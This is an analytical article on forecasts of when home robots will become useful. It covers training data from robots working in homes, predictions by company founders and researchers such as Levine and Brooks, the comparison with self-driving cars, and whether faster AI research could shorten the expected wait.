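Companies can gather useful data by putting unfinished robots into homes. Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan told AFP that developers learn more from sending a robot out than from keeping it in the lab. The supervisor who met Hu said that data from homes is more valuable than data from training in factories because every client's home is different. Sunday describes a "flywheel" in which doing one chore reliably helps sell robots, the robots record their work, and the recordings improve the model. Its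 chief executive, Tony Zhao, said in July that the company's advance would greatly shorten the wait for autonomous home robots, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). If he is right, early sales could bring the estimated date of 2034 forward.

Robots working in homes have so far produced little training data. X Square's 400 orders of three hours each come to at most 1,200 hours. If Spirit AI's 1,000 contractors each recorded five usable hours a day, they would match that in about a quarter of a day. The table assumes that each home robot works two hours a day and records all of it.

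| Robots in homes | Hours a year | Time to record 1 million hours | Time to record Goldberg's 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,600 | 68 years | 60,000 years |
| 100 | 73,000 | 14 years | 12,000 years |
| 10,000 | 7.3 million | 7 weeks | 120 years |
| 1 million | 730 million | Half a day | 1.2 years |

Ten thousand working robots would therefore produce more data than any data company of 2026, but GigaAI's hundred would take 14 years to collect as much as Mifeng already has. A company probably can't sell ten thousand robots until they are useful, which makes the argument for early sales circular.

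Home robots add more to the variety of training data than to the number of hours. Robots for hire add especially varied data because they work in many homes, while a family's own robot works in only one. A robot for hire that visited two new homes a day, 300 days a year, would reach 600 homes, so 17 such robots could cover in a year the 10,000 households that Luo of Agibot thought might be enough. X Square has enough robots for this but apparently too few customers. The supervisor said its Beijing fleet alone had "dozens" of robots, which implies no more than about 17 visits per robot so far.

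The range of tasks is narrower. Memo's 1,860 garments provide plenty of data on handling clothes but none on handling dishes. Even the clothing data may add little, because a robot that succeeds 99% of the time mostly records what it can already do. The roughly 17 probable failures are more useful to Sunday's engineers than the rest. Remote operators partly make up for these limits. NEO's dependence on them makes it a doubtful purchase, but whenever an operator steers it through a chore it can't do alone, 1X gets a demonstration on its own hardware in a real home, which is among the scarcest data in the field.

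Sunday's history suggests that a company can get most of the variety in its training data without a fleet of robots. It has sent thousands of sensor gloves to people who record chores in their own homes, and Zhao says each glove costs about $200 to make. In an experiment for *ACT-2 Preview*, Sunday trained versions of Memo's model on different amounts of this human data, then gave each the same final training. Without any human data, the robot folded successfully in 96% of attempts in the places where it had trained and 14% elsewhere. Success elsewhere rose to 90% with an eighth of the data and 100% with all of it. Each rate is based on 50 attempts.

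That result supports Gao's view that data determines whether a robot can work in an unfamiliar home. It also makes eight years seem long for any chore that people can demonstrate while wearing gloves. In November 2025 Eric Vishria, a partner at Sunday's investor Benchmark, said, "We have about one-millionth of the data we need." Eight months later, Memo was folding 99% of the shirts and trousers in its test. Sunday can't have multiplied its data a millionfold in that time, so either Vishria greatly overestimated the data needed or he was thinking of much more than laundry.

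## Other forecasts and how such forecasts have fared

Gao's forecast is one of many about when robots will become useful. Spirit AI's founders had made several before September 2026, and rival companies and academic researchers have made their own. Many of them predict a "ChatGPT moment", but they don't all mean the same thing by it, and a forecast of when a better robot model will arrive doesn't establish when robots will be useful at home.

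### Spirit AI's earlier forecasts

The table converts the founders' earlier statements into calendar dates. The first two come from Han's interview in KrASIA, the January one from *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark*, and the August 2026 one from AInauten, which summarised his conversation with Bloomberg in a few lines.

| Made in | By | Forecast | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
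| 2025 | Han | Sales for narrow jobs, such as folding clothes for laundromats | 2027–2028 |
| 2025 | Han | 10% of people own a robot | 2035 |
| August 2025 or earlier | Gao | GPT-3.5 stage (70–80% of almost any request) | About 2029 |
| January 2026 | Han | A wider range of service robots | 2028 or January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Han | "ChatGPT moment" | By August 2029 |

Four of the five forecasts agree with what Gao told Reuters. Gao expects robots in shops and other commercial services in about September 2028, which is within Han's range for service robots. Han's "ChatGPT moment" matches Gao's GPT-3.5 stage in name and date.

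Gao also described a later stage to Reuters, a "mature, autonomous 'GPT-4.0' era", according to AsiaOne. He gave no date for it and mentioned it only to say that research on robot safety would become more practical then. But a robot that people can leave alone in a house presumably belongs to that era, which would explain why he expects robots to reach homes at least five years after the GPT-3.5 stage.

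Han's 10% is the exception. He called it a long-term goal, so it isn't strictly a forecast, and he didn't say which country he meant. In China, 10% would be about 140 million robots. Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 suggests that companies will ship roughly 45,000 humanoids worldwide this year. To put 140 million into use by the end of 2035, annual shipments would have to grow by a factor of about 2.3 every year and reach 80 million in the last year, nearly as many as the cars the world builds annually.

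Shipments have recently grown faster than that, but from almost nothing. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that SpaceX increased its cumulative number of Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for any complex technology. If humanoid shipments grew by 38% a year, the total would be under three million by the end of 2035, about 2% of Han's goal for China alone.

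The goal also contradicts Gao's estimate. If the first robots enter homes in September 2034, nearly all of the 140 million would have to arrive within about a year. Either Han has given up the goal, the two founders disagree about homes, or Han was counting robots that people own but use at work.

### When rivals expect a breakthrough

Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, said in March 2026 that humanoid robots needed about two more years of technical progress to reach their ChatGPT moment, CnTechPost reported. That would be around March 2028, more than a year before the end of Han's range. Like Gao, Wang blamed a shortage of data. He gave no success rate for the milestone, so it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

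GigaAI, whose robot made breakfast in a model apartment, is aiming for the same milestone as Gao, a "GPT-3 moment". Machine Heart's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling* describes the company's 12-month plan for three successive models. GigaAI wants the last, GigaBrain-3, to reach that milestone after training on 10 million hours of video and one million hours of recordings that include actions. The first model was due in the third quarter of 2026, so the plan ends around the middle of 2027.

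GigaAI and Spirit AI name the same date, but their agreement is weak evidence because they didn't arrive at it independently. Their models have scored within two percentage points of each other on RoboChallenge, and both companies borrow the milestone's name from OpenAI. Both also need investors to believe in roughly the same method, and a flaw in that method would make both of them late.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has been the least consistent. In August 2025 he expected the breakthrough within five years at the latest, or by 2030. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a year later he expected it in two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest, which moved his latest date to 2036. *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (China Daily, 2026) reported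 that in October, two months after that, he thought it could come within a year or two, in 2027 or 2028.

The last change is smaller than it looks from the headlines. He gave a range in August but only an early possibility in October. The fast end moved forward by about a year, and he didn't say whether he had dropped the slow end.

Wang Xingxing defined his milestone as robots completing about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, from spoken or written instructions. A robot that met this standard would complete about 64% of tasks overall if it failed at everything in the other settings, and close to 80% if it did almost as well there. The milestone is about as demanding as Gao's GPT-3.5 stage and far more demanding than the reasonable attempts Gao expects by mid-2027. Wang Xingxing's October date is therefore one to two years earlier than Spirit AI's for a comparable stage.

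Either date requires very fast progress. This autumn, Nguyen and colleagues tested systems on tasks that operators made up in real places, and the systems completed about 31% of attempts at even the easier tasks.

Some people doubt that there will be a single breakthrough. In 2025, 36Kr's interviewer told Han that a report by the investment firm Coatue had suggested robots might never have a ChatGPT moment. Goldberg also expects robots to spread gradually, from one application to the next. Even a sudden improvement in the AI model would reach homes slowly, because someone has to build and deliver every robot. ChatGPT could reach millions of people in weeks because they already owned the computers they needed to use it.

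### When researchers expect robots in homes

The earliest serious estimate for homes comes from Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley. Patel interviewed him in September 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, about a robot that runs a household without help. Levine described an owner who tells the robot once when to have dinner ready, which day to do the laundry and when to ask about the shopping, and then leaves it to work for six months or a year.

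Levine was reluctant to give a year for this and first said only that it would take less than ten years. When Patel pressed him on whether his median was more than five, he answered that five was a good median, which implies 2030. He made the estimate conditional on some luck and on research going as planned.

Even so, his estimate is hard to reconcile with Gao's. A median of five years means even odds that such a robot exists by September 2030, while Gao's "at least eight years" rules it out until 2034. Levine's robot is among the most demanding household robots anyone has described, so differing definitions don't explain the gap.

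Levine cared more about when robots would start doing useful work and learning from it. He hoped that within one or two years a robot would do a job people wanted done, and do it well enough that they could leave it to the robot. Sunday's Memo, which folded laundry in 20 homes this autumn, arguably met that description about a year later. One success on an easier forecast is weak evidence about the harder one, but it suggests that Levine isn't a careless optimist.

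Rodney Brooks expects a much longer wait. He makes "no earlier than" forecasts and has published an update on them every year since 2018. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) still includes his forecast for a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By July 2026 he thought both dates risked being too early, because nobody had demonstrated the ability even in a laboratory.

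This robot only has to move around, not do chores such as washing a plate. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with people's beyond 2036, though he says it may improve a great deal.

Few people have as much experience with robots in homes as he does. iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into them, and he complains that the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. However, "almost any" home is a demanding standard, and a company could sell millions of robots to people with tidy single-storey flats before anyone met it.

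The best-known survey falls between these extremes, though its question was different. For *The Future(s) of Unpaid Work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on various household and care tasks could be automated within ten years. The average estimate was 39%, and estimates for individual tasks ranged from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping.

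The survey's ten-year forecast runs to about 2033, close to Gao's earliest date. But the experts estimated what technology could do, whether or not families would buy it, and they considered other technology as well as robots. Shopping probably ranked first because people can already order groceries online. At an average of 39%, machines would do only some of the chores, much less than in the household Levine has in mind.

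| Forecaster | What would be possible | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | A robot runs a household for months without help | 2030 (median) |
| 65 experts | Technology takes over 39% of the time spent on domestic tasks | About 2033 |
| Gao | Robots enter homes | 2034 or later |
| Brooks | An affordable robot gets around almost any American home | 2035 or later |

Forecasters who have worked more with robots in people's homes tend to give later dates, but there are so few forecasters that this could easily be a coincidence.

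### Judging the record

Forecasts with a minimum date are hard to get wrong. Gao's "at least eight years" will have been right whether useful home robots arrive in 2035 or 2080. In 2018, for example, Brooks predicted that robots able to give older people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing, would arrive no earlier than 2028. He has now marked the forecast as correct, 18 months early, though he says he had been "way too optimistic" about the research such robots needed.

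He grades his own forecasts and concluded in January that they had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall, even though many readers considered him a pessimist in 2018. If a sceptic's minimum dates tend to be too early, a founder's dates may also be too early.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, expected domestic humanoids to be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, his forecast is broadly right, since most home robots are still on trial or on order. But Marcus predicted only that getting robots to work in homes would be very hard, which is compatible with both Levine's date and Gao's.

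Optimistic forecasts for humanoids date back to at least the 1990s. Brooks, who started building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, has republished a slide from a 1998 talk. He says he was making much the same sales pitch then as humanoid companies make today. The pitch could be right this time, because nobody in 1998 had a model that could follow a spoken request. But people have been making it for 28 years, which is a reason to look at what forecasters gain from it.

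### Forecasters' interests

A founder who needs money has good reason to promise an early breakthrough. Han told KrASIA in 2025 that his field hadn't raised enough money and would certainly need more funding rounds. He also predicted that investors who doubted embodied AI would change their minds by the end of the year, which is probably the most successful forecast anyone at the company has made. Spirit AI had just raised 528 million yuan ($73.9 million) at the time, and by September 2026 its total had passed $670 million.

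Gao's mid-2027 date could help Spirit AI raise its next round of funding or sell shares to the public. He declined to discuss any plans for a public offering, Reuters reported in *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*.

His late date for homes is a little more believable than the early one, since it postpones the company's largest market. But it also helps a company that sells to factories. It makes Spirit AI's choice of market look sensible and gives investors a reason to be wary of rivals that sell home robots, and nobody can hold the company to it for eight years.

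Other forecasters' predictions fit their businesses equally well. GigaAI and Sunday want to sell robots to households and describe homes as the next step. Physical Intelligence builds models for any robot and any task, and its co-founder predicts the earliest date for a robot that can do everything in a house. Brooks, whose company's wheeled robots work in warehouses and factories, thinks humanoids are overrated. People also choose a business because of what they believe, so the pattern doesn't prove that any of these forecasters is insincere.

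Wang Xingxing's change of mind in August is the hardest case to interpret. Shares in Unitree, the company he founded, began trading on 19 August 2026 and closed 460% higher. The next day he told the World Robot Conference that the breakthrough might be ten years away. A founder trying to raise the share price would probably not have said this, but Unitree had already collected its $900 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Wang had been more optimistic the year before, when the company had not yet listed.

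In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted several heads of humanoid companies who thought their industry was overhyped, in an article that Brooks discusses. Their statements deserve more weight because they go against the speakers' own interests. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, said humanoids were not yet well-defined products and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. Seven months later Weave was taking orders for its own home robot, which doesn't contradict his comparison, since Apple sold the Newton too.

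### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long the step from a good demonstration to wide use can take. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, dates the stages from his own experience:

- In 1987 he sat through a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich.
- In 2007 a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, persuaded people that such cars might be practical.
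- In 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis, onto a Californian highway and safely back.

Waymo had a service in five major American cities in 2025, thirteen years after a convincing ride in a self-driving car. It planned to reach ten in 2026, but in May it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

If household robots took as long as cars did, they would reach a similar stage in late 2037, counting from Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding demonstration in October 2024, or in 2040, counting from Gao's mid-2027 milestone. Gao allows about seven years between that milestone and the first robots in homes, roughly half the time cars needed, so his estimate is optimistic by this comparison.

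The comparison depends on its starting point, and nobody can say which robot demonstration corresponds to the 2012 ride. Starting from the Munich car instead would move the estimate for household robots to the 2060s.

Levine has also given reasons why robots should develop faster than self-driving cars. When Patel asked whether his five years would turn out to be twenty, he replied that when Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, software couldn't reliably recognise its surroundings outside the conditions engineers had prepared it for. He said robots start with much better software. They can also begin with one small job, while a car has to cope with the whole road from the first day. And a robot can usually correct a mistake and learn from it. Levine gave the example of a child washing the dishes. Most parents would leave the child alone for a while, but they wouldn't let the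 same child drive.

These arguments are good for laundry and dishes but weaker for stairs, hot pans and toddlers, which a robot that runs the whole house can't avoid. Self-driving cars also had advantages. All roads follow similar rules, a taxi can earn money for most of the day, and engineers could collect data on real streets with a driver ready to take over.

Waymo's cars still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered about 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at some of them. The requests became backlogged, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. Brooks also describes workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a taxi door that a passenger left open.

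A company with a million home robots would need similar help, and a robot stuck in a locked house is harder to reach than a taxi in the street. If the definition of success expands to include robots that need remote helpers, as it did for cars, home robots could meet it before 2034 without doing what people now expect of them.

### Whether faster AI research would shorten the wait

Wang Xingxing explained his October forecast by pointing to progress in general-purpose AI. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade had been "not believing in AI enough", and that Unitree was trying GPT-6 on many kinds of robots with good results. According to China Daily, he thought GPT-7, which OpenAI is due to release next year, might completely remove the remaining obstacles.

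AI can also speed up the development of robots. Unitree is working on a loop in which an AI system tests a robot's control code, scores the result and improves the code with help from people before the next test. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the aim is to make movements more precise, because Unitree's robots tend to go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres.

How much time this could save depends on what the eight years consist of. Suppose that a share *f* of the wait is research that AI makes *k* times faster, and that nothing can hurry the rest. The wait is then

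*t* = 8 × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

years. If half of the wait is research and AI makes it ten times faster, eight years shrink to 4.4. If only a quarter is research, they shrink to 6.2, and even infinitely fast research couldn't bring them below six.

The formula assumes that research and everything else happen one after the other, but in practice companies collect data while they do research. If data is the bottleneck, as Gao says, faster research shortens the wait only by reducing the amount of data needed. It can't speed up the recording, which robot companies have to do themselves, as researchers from Physical Intelligence point out in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

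However, a method that needs less data could reach the target much sooner. If the stock of data multiplies by *g* each year, cutting the data needed by a factor of *d* brings the date forward by ln(*d*)/ln(*g*) years. In one of the simulated comparisons by Yu and colleagues, a very large model did as well with ten demonstrations of each task as a small one did with fifty. If that fivefold reduction held for housework in general and the stock doubled every year, the date would move forward by 2.3 years. A hundredfold reduction would move it forward by 6.6 years, most of Gao's eight-year estimate.

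Levine described two ways general AI progress might produce such savings. Once Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model was good enough, people could improve it by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do next, such as putting a cup in the sink, without steering its arms. Language models can also supply common sense about mistakes the robot has never made, such as falling on a slippery floor, because they were trained on text that describes them.

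A robot can't learn from either method how hard to turn a bottle cap. Faster research could shorten the wait for a capable model by years but leave the time needed for safety tests, manufacturing and repairs nearly unchanged. Companies would also still need time to find out how their robots hold up in homes, because parts such as grippers would wear out at the same rate.

Wang Xingxing's hope for GPT-7 will be easy to check, because Artificial Analysis can give the model the simulated dishwasher test that this year's models nearly always failed.
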